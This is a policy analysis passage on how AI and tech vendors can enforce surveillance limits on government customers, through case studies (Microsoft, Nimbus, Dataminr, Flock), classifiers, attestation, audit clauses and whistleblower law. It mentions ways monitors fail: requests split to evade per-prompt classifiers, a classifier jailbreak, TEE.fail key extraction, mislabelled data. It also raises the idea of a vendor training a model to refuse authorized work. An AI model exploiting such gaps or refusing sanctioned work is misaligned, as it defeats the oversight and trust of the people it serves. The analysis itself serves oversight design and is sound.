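On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying others, such as cybersecurity. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objects that nobody examined the contents of the data. Microsoft acted despite this gap in the findings.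 An AI vendor could negotiate a similar right to suspend a service when usage records look suspicious, leaving the agency to explain its use. An agency on a classified network might answer that the explanation is secret, so the contract would have to specify what happens then.

Microsoft acted seven weeks after the Guardian's article. Sources told the newspaper that as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls had left the Netherlands within days of publication, and that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army replied to questions about this, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review*. The army had earlier said that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings.

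The move may not have been complete. *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (The Yeshiva World, October 2026) describes court filings in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of phone conversations. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access to the services that stored them. If so, Israel lost access to some data in the shut-off, although officials had reportedly spent weeks preparing for it. The shut-off also affected an ordinary criminal case, which a vendor working only from billing records could hardly have predicted.

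Microsoft has since promised to improve how it reviews national security deals before signing them, and to reexamine how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign markets. It has also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These changes address the problem in the first review, when some employees apparently didn't share everything they knew, but they don't give Microsoft any new way to see what a customer is doing.

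### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon's contract with Israel would probably have prevented them from doing what Microsoft did. They signed the $1.2 billion deal, Project Nimbus, in 2021 to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an October 2025 +972 investigation republished by The Wire, reports on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the investigation, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties if they did.

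According to the ministry's analysis of the deal, Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon wants, and the ban on cutting off service resembles the instruction in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum.

Before Google won the Project Nimbus contract, an internal report warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). The report also estimated that the project could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. A consultancy that Google hired recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, with little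 chance for Google to leave.

Google insists that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Project Nimbus. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that, according to a contract overview on Israel's public procurement site, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. Israel keeps these adjusted terms confidential. Google's claim could be partly right, because its later internal report indicates that Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy. But Google thought Israel was unlikely to break this policy, which it apparently understood to be mainly about things like computer viruses and sexual imagery. According to the same internal report, any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be resolved in whatever way was "most advantageous to the customer".

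The deal also called for a team of Google employees, all Israeli nationals with security clearances, to receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. A vendor's cleared staff on a secret project may therefore be barred from telling their employer about a breach.

No one has reported Google or Amazon cutting off an Israeli user under the Nimbus contract. The EFF, which wrote to both companies in late 2024, complained in April 2026 that neither had taken meaningful action. Amazon says it doesn't have visibility into its customers' workloads. Israel's finance ministry denies that it makes companies break the law and won't discuss the contract's terms.

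### Twitter and Dataminr

Twitter barred companies that bought its data from using or reselling it for surveillance. It could enforce this rule, but interpreted it narrowly. Dataminr, which Twitter partly owned, was one of the largest buyers. It scanned public tweets as they appeared and sold customers alerts about breaking events.

In May 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving US intelligence agencies, which had been trying out Dataminr's alerts. That October the ACLU published police records about a smaller company, Geofeedia, which had marketed social media data to police as a way to monitor protests. Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access the same day. In December, after another ACLU inquiry, Dataminr stopped letting fusion centers, where local police and federal agencies share intelligence, use a tool that searched tweets by location.

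Police kept receiving Dataminr's alerts. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the company had alerted police to the locations of protests after the murder of George Floyd, and in 2023 that it had sent the US Marshals Service alerts about abortion-rights demonstrations. The companies argued that Dataminr delivered news to emergency workers and did not conduct surveillance.

This defense has some merit, because an officer who receives an alert about a blocked highway hasn't searched for anybody, whereas Geofeedia let police choose a place and read what people there were posting. But steady alerts about one march give police much of the information they would get from a search. Twitter's rule didn't define surveillance, so Twitter had to decide which of these practices counted, and it made money from its decision. The language OpenAI has published from its Pentagon contract also leaves "surveillance"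 undefined.

Twitter's data also reached the police through an intermediary, Dataminr, as an AI vendor's model does when an integrator supplies it. Twitter could inspect what Dataminr sold and threaten to cut off the company's access to Twitter data, but it had no contract with the officers who read the alerts. The agencies could stay with Dataminr because it offered a product that Twitter would allow.

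### Flock Safety

Flock Safety sells cameras that read license plates, and its network lets police in one town search the cameras of another. By August 2025 it operated in more than 4,000 communities. State laws and customers set most of the limits on its network. A 2023 Illinois law, for example, forbids sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Flock says in *Does Flock Share Data with ICE* that customers own their data and decide who can see it.

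Flock's network logs each search and the reason the officer typed, and outsiders used these logs to find the problems. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had been running searches for immigration authorities, according to The Record's *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash*. Police from outside Illinois also allegedly used the network to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. IPM Newsroom's *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* reports that this case led the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, to audit Flock.

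The audit sampled 12 local police agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois license plate data through a pilot program. The television station WAND quoted Giannoulias as saying that Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot. Giannoulias said the access broke state law but did not say that the border agency had sought immigration-related information, according to an Associated Press report in Capitol Fax, *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025).

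In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2025), admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had run limited pilots with two federal agencies. His staff found this by reviewing the same logs that customers use. Flock could have found the problem much earlier, so a vendor that negotiates for logs also needs to assign someone to read them.

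Flock paused the pilots in August 2025 and later ended them. It also added a label that identifies federal agencies when they ask for access. Where state law forbids searches concerning civil immigration or reproductive care, new filters block searches that give such a reason. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* contrasts these filters with after-the-fact audits. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that a year later the company let cities block outside searches tied to immigration.

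Federal agents can also get Flock data by asking a local officer to run a search, although Flock says that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has no "direct access" to its platform. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that local police appeared to be running such searches, because search logs listed reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration". Flock has disputed some findings of this kind. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), the company accused researchers of factual errors in a report on Washington State.

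The filters depend on officers giving honest reasons. An officer who types "investigation" instead of "immigration" could get past a keyword filter, and the search would look ordinary in the log. Blocking searches that give honest reasons could therefore make the remaining violations harder to find. Logs also do little against personal misuse if nobody checks the stated reasons against real cases. Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reported in August on officers accused of using Flock to track friends, relatives and romantic partners.

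Flock has kept adding controls partly because many of its customers want them. Officials in Santa Cruz, California, worried that they could not keep their city's data from helping federal immigration enforcement, and some cities have left Flock's network. An AI vendor on a classified network has no such customers, because the agency it would be restraining is the one paying.

### Substitution by a rival supplier

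A vendor's power to stop a use depends on how easily the user can get the same thing elsewhere. Reportedly, Unit 8200 turned to Amazon, and federal agents turned to local police with Flock accounts. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, xAI and OpenAI were ready to supply AI for classified networks.

Competition between vendors can also keep limits out of a contract. Google and Amazon reportedly won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. Israel's planned move of the call archive from Microsoft to Amazon would have taken it from a vendor that could object and given it to one that had promised not to. A vendor that insists on enforceable limits may lose the bid, and the public may never hear about it.

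Switching still takes time and money. Israel apparently lost access to some recordings despite its preparations, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Replacing an AI model may be easier than moving an archive, since the agency keeps its own data and mainly has to connect and test the new model. Replacing a model that is much better than its competitors would be harder, as the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos during the lawsuit suggests. A limit shared by every leading vendor would be hardest to avoid.

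### What publicity hides

These few cases are known because they became news. Journalists and officials exposed most of the alleged misuse, but this may exaggerate how much vendors depend on outsiders, since a company that noticed a breach itself and quietly persuaded the agency to stop would have little reason to announce it. Surveillance that neither the vendor nor a journalist discovered is also missing, and could be much more common. The cases therefore can't show how often usage policies work, but they do show that a company can miss large-scale surveillance on its own servers even while looking for it.

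Outsiders would have a harder time detecting misuse on a US classified network. Reporters and officials could obtain Flock's logs, often under public records laws, because police departments hold them, but an intelligence agency can withhold classified logs. The tweets behind Dataminr's alerts were public. Microsoft could disable its service remotely because the customer's data was in a commercial data center, and it didn't have to fear a supply-chain designation at home because the customer was a foreign ministry. Nimbus has the most similar contract terms, but Google's internal reports describe it as covering unclassified work, with a separate contract for classified work. Israeli intelligence officers spoke to +972 despite secrecy, but an American who leaks classified information risks prison.

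The table scores each case on the five conditions for enforcing a limit.

| Condition | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Nimbus | Twitter and Dataminr | Flock |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| The words cover the conduct | Yes. The terms ban mass surveillance of civilians. | No. Israel may reportedly make any use that its own law allows. | Partly. Twitter did not count news alerts as surveillance. | Partly. The rules vary by state and city. |
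| Someone can see the conduct | Partly. Microsoft checked business records but not content. | Barely. Google expected "very limited visibility". | Partly. Twitter could inspect the product but not how police used it. | Partly. Logs cover every search, but officers type their own reasons. |
| Someone other than the user judges | Yes. Microsoft decided, with advice from a law firm. | No. Conflicts are resolved in Israel's favor. | Partly. Twitter decided, but had a stake in Dataminr. | Yes. State officials and cities can review searches. |
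| The enforcer can stop the use | Yes, though much of the data had reportedly already moved. | No. Cutting off service would bring penalties. | Yes, by cutting off the reseller's data. | Partly. Local police can search for an agency that has lost access. |
| The enforcer can bear the cost | Yes. Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. | Untested. Google expected billions in revenue. | Doubtful. Twitter cut off Geofeedia but kept selling to Dataminr. | Yes. Customers were leaving because the limits were too weak. |

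## Technical controls inside classified systems

Reporters and state officials can't get the logs of a classified network, so detecting forbidden surveillance there would depend largely on software. Anthropic has described handing over its model and keeping almost no technical control of it, while OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards around a model that stays in the cloud.

### Claude Gov

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and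 sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguards are reduced to a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't block a request or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Lin described the usage policy, which includes the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

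Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon was claiming it could sabotage military operations. But the government didn't rebut the declaration and relied on Ramasamy's description of how the Pentagon tests new models. Anthropic likewise told the appeals court in Washington that there was no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

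In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a US strike on February 28 that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said (The Next Web, 2026). He still maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Since he did not know how Claude was used, he could only have been describing how the system is supposed to work. Bloomberg could ask about the strike because it was public, but a search through Americans' phone locations might never be disclosed.

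Anthropic's lack of control over Claude inside classified systems helped it in Judge Lin's court. The Pentagon stopped warning that the company might shut Claude off during an operation and instead pointed to the risk from model updates. But that lack of control also meant the company could not have stopped an analyst from using Claude to profile Americans.

Updates give a vendor some influence. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and it could make the new model more reluctant to analyze Americans' data. However, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. The Pentagon would probably notice a marked increase in refusals and could keep the old version. Trying this would also be legally risky. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because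 the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### OpenAI's account of its own design

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack around its cloud-only Pentagon deployment. It says it does not supply models with the guardrails turned off or put models on "edge devices", such as drones and other hardware in the field. It can run and update classifiers, which are smaller programs that read prompts or answers and estimate whether they break a rule. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon isn't crossing its red lines.

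Keeping the model off edge devices does much more to limit its use in weapons than in surveillance, because a drone may need a model on board, but an analyst can profile a million people with one running in a data center. Cloud-only deployment helps prevent surveillance only if OpenAI's software and staff can monitor how the model is used.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The government released the contract to The Intercept with the section on system oversight blacked out. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told the publication that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and OpenAI denies having agreed to "minimal refusal rates".

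No outsider has publicly confirmed whether the classifiers are running on the classified network, what they look for, or whether they can block a request. Outsiders also haven't established whether alerts reach OpenAI, how much its cleared staff can read, or who owns the servers. OpenAI's right to update classifiers may conflict with President Trump's June memorandum, which requires agencies to approve material changes.

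In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI built, because Amodei was a rival who had just lost the Pentagon's business and he wrote it within hours of OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its design is much stronger than Claude Gov's, because OpenAI would at least have a way to notice a violation.

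### What each control can do

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The table shows what would happen to the main controls if a vendor handed its weights to an agency.

| Control | What it can see | Who holds the switch | After a handover of the weights |
|--|--|--|--|
| Trained refusals | The conversation and any files in it | The vendor, until delivery | They arrive with the model, but the agency can remove them |
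| Classifiers | Prompts and answers, often one exchange at a time | Whoever runs the servers | They work only if the agency keeps running them |
| Access limits | Which users and databases the model is connected to | Whoever manages the accounts and connections | They can stay in place, but the agency controls them |
| Tamper-evident logs | Every event that the software records | Whoever runs the logging software | The agency can stop logging, but an outside check can still expose changes to old entries |
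| Remote shut-off | Nothing by itself | The vendor, if it controls the servers or the accounts | The vendor loses it |

Trained refusals are useful on an isolated network because they need no connection to the vendor. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles that include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom", according to a company declaration quoted by the D.C. Circuit. Claude might therefore refuse a blunt request to list a president's critics. But it would have more trouble with a request that sounds like ordinary intelligence work, because it can't check the user's stated purpose. A refusal also doesn't alert the vendor if the vendor can't see the conversation.

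Access limits can prevent a violation even when nobody would have recognized it as one. The FBI's changed defaults suggest that such limits work well against carelessness. But they don't restrain an agency that has decided to connect the model to Americans' data, unless someone outside the agency has to approve the connection.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change past entries without being detected. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an entry from March changes every fingerprint from March onward. If somebody outside the agency already has a copy of the latest fingerprint, checking the log against that copy will reveal the change. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so an agency could in principle release one every day from a classified network.

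The method can't show that the log was complete to begin with. The FBI's "advanced filter" didn't log its searches at all, and a perfect chain of fingerprints would not have revealed them. A vendor would need the software to write the log entry before the model receives the prompt, so that an unlogged request gets no answer. Somebody would still have to read the entries, which depends more on audit rights and clearances than on software.

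Remote shut-off is the most powerful control on the list and the one the government likes least. Microsoft was able to use it against Unit 8200 because the company ran the servers, but the June memorandum rules it out for AI systems that US national security agencies depend on. Even a switch that suspends only one account or database connection could violate the memorandum if it blocked a lawful use.

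### Whose data it is

An analyst might give a model a file of phone locations and ask which phones were near a certain building on Saturday evening and who owns them. If the phones belong to foreigners in Karachi, the request may be ordinary intelligence work. If an agency bought the file and the phones belong to Americans in Pittsburgh, OpenAI reads its contract as forbidding the request. If the agency got the Pittsburgh records with a court order, the request could be lawful, though the vendor's terms might still forbid it.

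The analyst could word each request the same way. A classifier that processes the file might identify Pittsburgh from the coordinates, but it couldn't determine whether a phone belongs to an American or to a Canadian tourist. It also couldn't determine how the agency got the file, because a purchased location record can look the same as one obtained by court order. If Claude collected more about US persons than its user intended, as Amodei warned the Pentagon it might, even the user wouldn't know in advance that the request would break the rule.

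A single prompt also doesn't show the scale of surveillance. An AI agent working through 50,000 phones might send a separate request for each one, and every request would look like an inquiry about one person. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately would miss the pattern. A simple count of how many different people an account's requests cover would be more likely to detect it.

Labeling the data would help more than a better classifier. The NSA built a database called Accumulo, released as open-source software in 2011, that attaches an access label to each entry. If location records carried a label such as "purchased, United States", ordinary software could keep them from the model without having to infer anyone's intent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a similar system for AI agents, called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of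 data came from and checks a rule before the agent acts on it. CaMeL was designed to stop malicious instructions hidden in documents, but a rule about purchased data could use the same tracking.

Such a system depends on accurate labels, and the agency would write them, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency sorted its own phone data into American and foreign locations. Anything the model writes from labeled data also has to carry those labels. Otherwise a summary of 10,000 Americans' movements would be an unlabeled document.

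### Ten prompts in a million

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that users send a model 1,000,000 prompts a day and that 10 of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90 percent of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted ones would flag 9 of the 10 forbidden prompts, along with about 1,000 permitted ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

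The vendor can raise the confidence threshold at which the classifier flags a prompt. The table assumes that this cuts false alarms to 0.001 percent and detection to 60 percent, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. All the figures are invented.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|--|--|--|
| Forbidden prompts flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Forbidden prompts missed | 1 | 4 |
| Permitted prompts flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
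| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 38% |
| Review time per day | 84 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The looser setting would require about ten full-time reviewers with security clearances. It would be unworkable as an automatic block because it would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, some possibly urgent.

The stricter setting misses four of the ten forbidden prompts each day, but a vendor mostly wants to find a surveillance program, which generates many prompts. If each forbidden prompt had an independent 60 percent chance of detection, the chance of missing all ten on a given day would be about 1 in 10,000. But real errors aren't independent, and if an analyst reuses a phrasing the classifier doesn't recognize, the classifier may miss every prompt for months.

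Grouping flags by account makes even the looser setting useful. An analyst who sends 200 permitted prompts a day would set off a false alarm about once every five days, so an account with nine flags in one day would stand out. Some of these accounts would be innocent, such as those of an office that vets Americans for security clearances and handles their personal details all day, but a reviewer would need to identify that office only once. To do any of this, the vendor has to know which flags came from the same account, and on Claude Gov it can't even see the scores.

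### How good classifiers have become

Published tests suggest that false alarm rates near 0.1 percent are realistic for some kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical and other weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of artificial attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million prompts. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a version that used much less computing power and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, or about 500 prompts per million.

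Anthropic also built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2025 it reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous questions, with no false alarms, in a test of only a few hundred artificial prompts. Even no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts would be statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1 percent, or 10,000 false alarms a day in the example above.

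Determined attackers can still get through. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's. The attack set off many flags while searching for a way through, so the researchers recommended looking for patterns across many requests, a defense that requires someone to receive the flags.

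These results probably overstate how well a classifier would detect forbidden surveillance. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous almost regardless of who asks, so a classifier can judge such requests mostly from their text. Classified traffic would also contain many lawful requests that closely resemble surveillance of Americans, whereas few ordinary customers ask about nerve agents. OpenAI gave no error rates for its classifiers when it described the Pentagon deal.

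On the other hand, resistance to attack may matter less inside an agency. Most of the violations in the FISA court's records were unintentional, and people who break a rule by accident have no reason to disguise their requests. A warning that a file seems to contain Americans' data might prevent many of these violations. A false warning would delay the user by a few seconds, while a false block could hold up an operation.

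A newer type of classifier reads a written policy each time it runs, so a vendor can change the policy without retraining the classifier. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A vendor could give such a classifier a surveillance ban almost word for word, together with the data's labels. But when OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard could apply several policies correctly at once, it succeeded less than half the time. Words like "deliberate" and "surveillance", whose meaning lawyers already dispute, would make a ban harder to apply.

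### Proving that the safeguards are running

Researchers are working on ways for an agency to prove that it left the safeguards in place without showing the vendor any secrets. The most mature method is remote attestation, which uses a protected area inside a chip. In a classified deployment it could work as follows:

1. The vendor delivers the weights in encrypted form, together with approved software that includes the classifier and the log.
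2. When the agency starts the system, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
4. If they match, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected area. If somebody has removed the classifier, the fingerprint changes and the model won't start.

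The agency would have a copy of the weights that it could use but not read, which avoids the handover problem as long as the hardware's protections aren't broken. The vendor wouldn't need to see any prompts. If the network is isolated, the key server would have to be inside it, or a cleared employee could bring in keys that expire after a month or so. The vendor could then shut off the model, though slowly, by not replacing an expiring key, so the Pentagon might object to this for the same reason it might object to other kinds of shut-off.

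Companies already sell and use much of this technology. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, lets an iPhone check a server's software before sending it data. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model queries by less than 7 percent. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests on a model in a protected area and proves which model it tested.

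Physical security is the main weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys that sign these fingerprints, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The agency being monitored would have that access, because it would own the building and employ the guards. With such a key, it could claim to be running software that it had removed. Attestation would therefore be good evidence against accidental changes or tampering by a single employee, but much weaker evidence against deliberate changes by the agency itself.

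*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate processor that checks whether the chips are following agreed rules. This is a design for future hardware, so an agency would have to buy the new chips before a vendor could rely on them.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, and related methods can hide the prompt too. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a full run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving a million prompts a day would occupy more than 10,000 machines around the clock. Leading models are far larger and would need more.

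An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. If the agency had skipped the classifier on 5 percent of its prompts, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time. If it had skipped the classifier on only ten prompts in a million, a sample of that size would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. The sample also has to come from a complete list of prompts, so unlogged requests are a problem here too.

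Faster proofs and stronger enclosures would still not show whose data the model was reading. A proof can establish that the approved classifier examined a file and passed it. But if an agency labeled a purchased file of Americans' locations as foreign intelligence, the proof would still be valid and the surveillance would go ahead.

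## Audit rights, cleared staff and outside overseers

If an agency mislabels a file of Americans' phone locations, any software that relies on the label can miss the error. To catch it, a person has to compare the label with the paperwork showing where the file came from. On a classified network, the agency decides who may see that paperwork.

### What an audit clause must specify

A clause that promised only "reasonable access to records" would let the agency decide almost everything that matters. The table lists more specific suggested terms, based on problems that weakened earlier oversight.

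| Term | What the clause could require | Problem it addresses |
|--|--|--|
| Logs | A record of every prompt, answer, retrieved file and connected database | The FBI's "advanced filter" did not log its searches |
| Retention | At least five years | One NSA program collected unauthorized data for about five years |
| Sampling | The auditor chooses the sample from all systems | The NSA's reviews left out some of its systems |
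| Data origin | The purchase record, court order or other authority for each dataset | Purchased data can look the same as data obtained by court order |
| Timing | An audit every three months, and within days of a warning | One NSA notice reached the FISA court eleven months late |
| Report | Full findings to the inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, and an unclassified conclusion to the vendor | The vendor can't act on a finding it never receives |

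Checking where data came from would probably be the best use of an auditor's time. Suppose an agency connects a model to 400 datasets and an auditor needs half an hour to check the paperwork for each. One person could finish in 200 hours, or five working weeks, but nobody could read a million prompts a day. This check would miss an analyst who pasted Americans' records straight into a prompt, so the auditor would still need to read a sample of prompts.

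Keeping logs for years creates its own privacy problem, because full prompts and answers may contain the information the contract is meant to protect. In 2011 the NSA had to start deleting certain intercepted messages after two years, and a log that kept copies of them for five would defeat the purpose of that limit. The clause could let the agency delete prompts and answers early but require it to keep the names of the datasets, the accounts that used them and the number of people each request covered.

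The contract language OpenAI has published contains none of these terms. They could be in the section on system oversight that the government blacked out. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but it would first have to learn of the breach from its classifiers or its staff.

The vendor may also need another company's cooperation. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. They include OpenAI and Google, as well as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing power. If one of those companies runs the servers, it may hold the logs, and its own contract would have to let it share them with the vendor.

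OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. Such a group could draft the same audit clause for every supplier, so that an agency couldn't escape audits by changing vendors. OpenAI described the group only as a forum for dialogue.

### OpenAI's people on the inside

OpenAI says that its engineers with security clearances will help the government use its models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It doesn't explain the researchers' role, which could mean reading flagged prompts every morning or joining a monthly call about the model's mistakes. OpenAI says they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like product support than enforcing limits on use.

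Engineers working beside a customer can still notice things that a classifier would miss, because they hear what an office is trying to do and usually know what is in the databases they connect to the model. But they mostly see the offices that ask for help, and an office that knows it is breaking the contract can avoid asking.

A clearance also doesn't entitle its holder to see everything classified at that level. To receive a piece of classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the person's government work requires that information. The most sensitive programs are divided into compartments, and officials must approve each person separately for each compartment. Two OpenAI engineers with the same Top Secret clearance could therefore be forbidden to discuss their work with each other.

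### One engineer's choices

Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a military command is fixing a slow database connection. The engineer notices a file of phone locations from Pittsburgh and sees an analyst asking the model to list every phone at a political rally. OpenAI reads its contract as forbidding this use.

The engineer could ask the analyst, who might explain that the file is artificial data for a training exercise. If the file is real, the engineer will want to tell OpenAI, but can't share the details with a manager who lacks a clearance. The engineer can share them with a cleared safety researcher only if the government has approved that researcher for the compartment and accepts that he or she needs to know.

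A company with classified contracts must have a cleared senior official and a cleared security officer, so in principle somebody in OpenAI's management could receive secrets. But that person may not have access to this program. The lawyer who would decide whether the analyst's request counts as "deliberate tracking" and the executive who would decide whether to terminate the contract also need access. The agency could keep a breach from all of them by denying them access. Google faced a similar arrangement under Project Nimbus.

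The engineer might try telling an uncleared manager only that there is "a problem with the surveillance clause". Even that could be classified, depending on what the agency has decided to keep secret about the program. The safest course is to ask the agency's security officer, who works for the customer. An engineer who guesses wrong could lose their clearance, and willfully disclosing some kinds of classified information is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

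Three laws cover reports to the government or Congress. Which ones apply depends largely on the customer.

| Law | When it could cover the engineer | Who may receive the report | Protection against retaliation |
|--|--|--|--|
| Section 4701 of title 10 | The customer is a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies | Inspectors general, members of Congress, contract officials and company managers who investigate misconduct, among others | An inspector general investigates, and the engineer can later sue the employer |
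| Section 3234 of title 50 | The customer is an intelligence agency | Inspectors general, the agency's head and the congressional intelligence committees, among others | The executive branch handles complaints, and the engineer has no clear right to sue |
| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 | The customer is an intelligence agency and the problem is an "urgent concern" | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None in the act itself, despite its name |

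The engineer at the military command would probably rely on Section 4701, which gives the best protection, but it doesn't permit anyone to share classified details with a manager who lacks a clearance. It may not apply if OpenAI holds an other transaction agreement, because the section refers to contracts and grants. Castellano's argument that these agreements are government contracts would help the engineer.

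These laws are also designed for reports of illegal acts and serious misconduct, and breaking a vendor's terms may be neither. If the Pentagon's lawyers believe tracing the phones is lawful, the engineer can report only a broken contract. Section 4701 does cover abuse of authority, which it defines to include arbitrary action inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract. An analyst's decision to ignore a clear ban might fit that definition, but following a lawyer's plausible reading of a vague ban probably wouldn't.

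The 1998 act's route to Congress can also fail. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president was an urgent concern, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the intelligence committees for weeks.

A vendor could use its contract to remove much of the uncertainty about reporting problems. The agency could agree to clear one of the vendor's lawyers for every program that uses the model, and to treat any report to that lawyer as authorized. An engineer who noticed a problem would then know whom to tell, and the company would learn of it from someone qualified to judge it.

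### Inspectors general, the Justice Department and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records throughout the department without relying on a vendor's audit clause. But the secretary of defense can stop an investigation involving intelligence matters if the secretary decides that national security requires it, and must then explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general can recommend that an office stop using a model in a certain way but can't order it to.

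Inspectors general have also become easier to remove in practice. In January 2025 President Trump fired more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) described the dismissals as part of a wider purge of officials. That September a federal judge ruled that the president had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and proper reasons, but didn't reinstate anyone. The offices still operate, and after the firings the Justice Department's inspector general published its detailed review of the FBI's searches. But their leaders now have reason to wonder whether an unwelcome finding about a favored program would get them fired.

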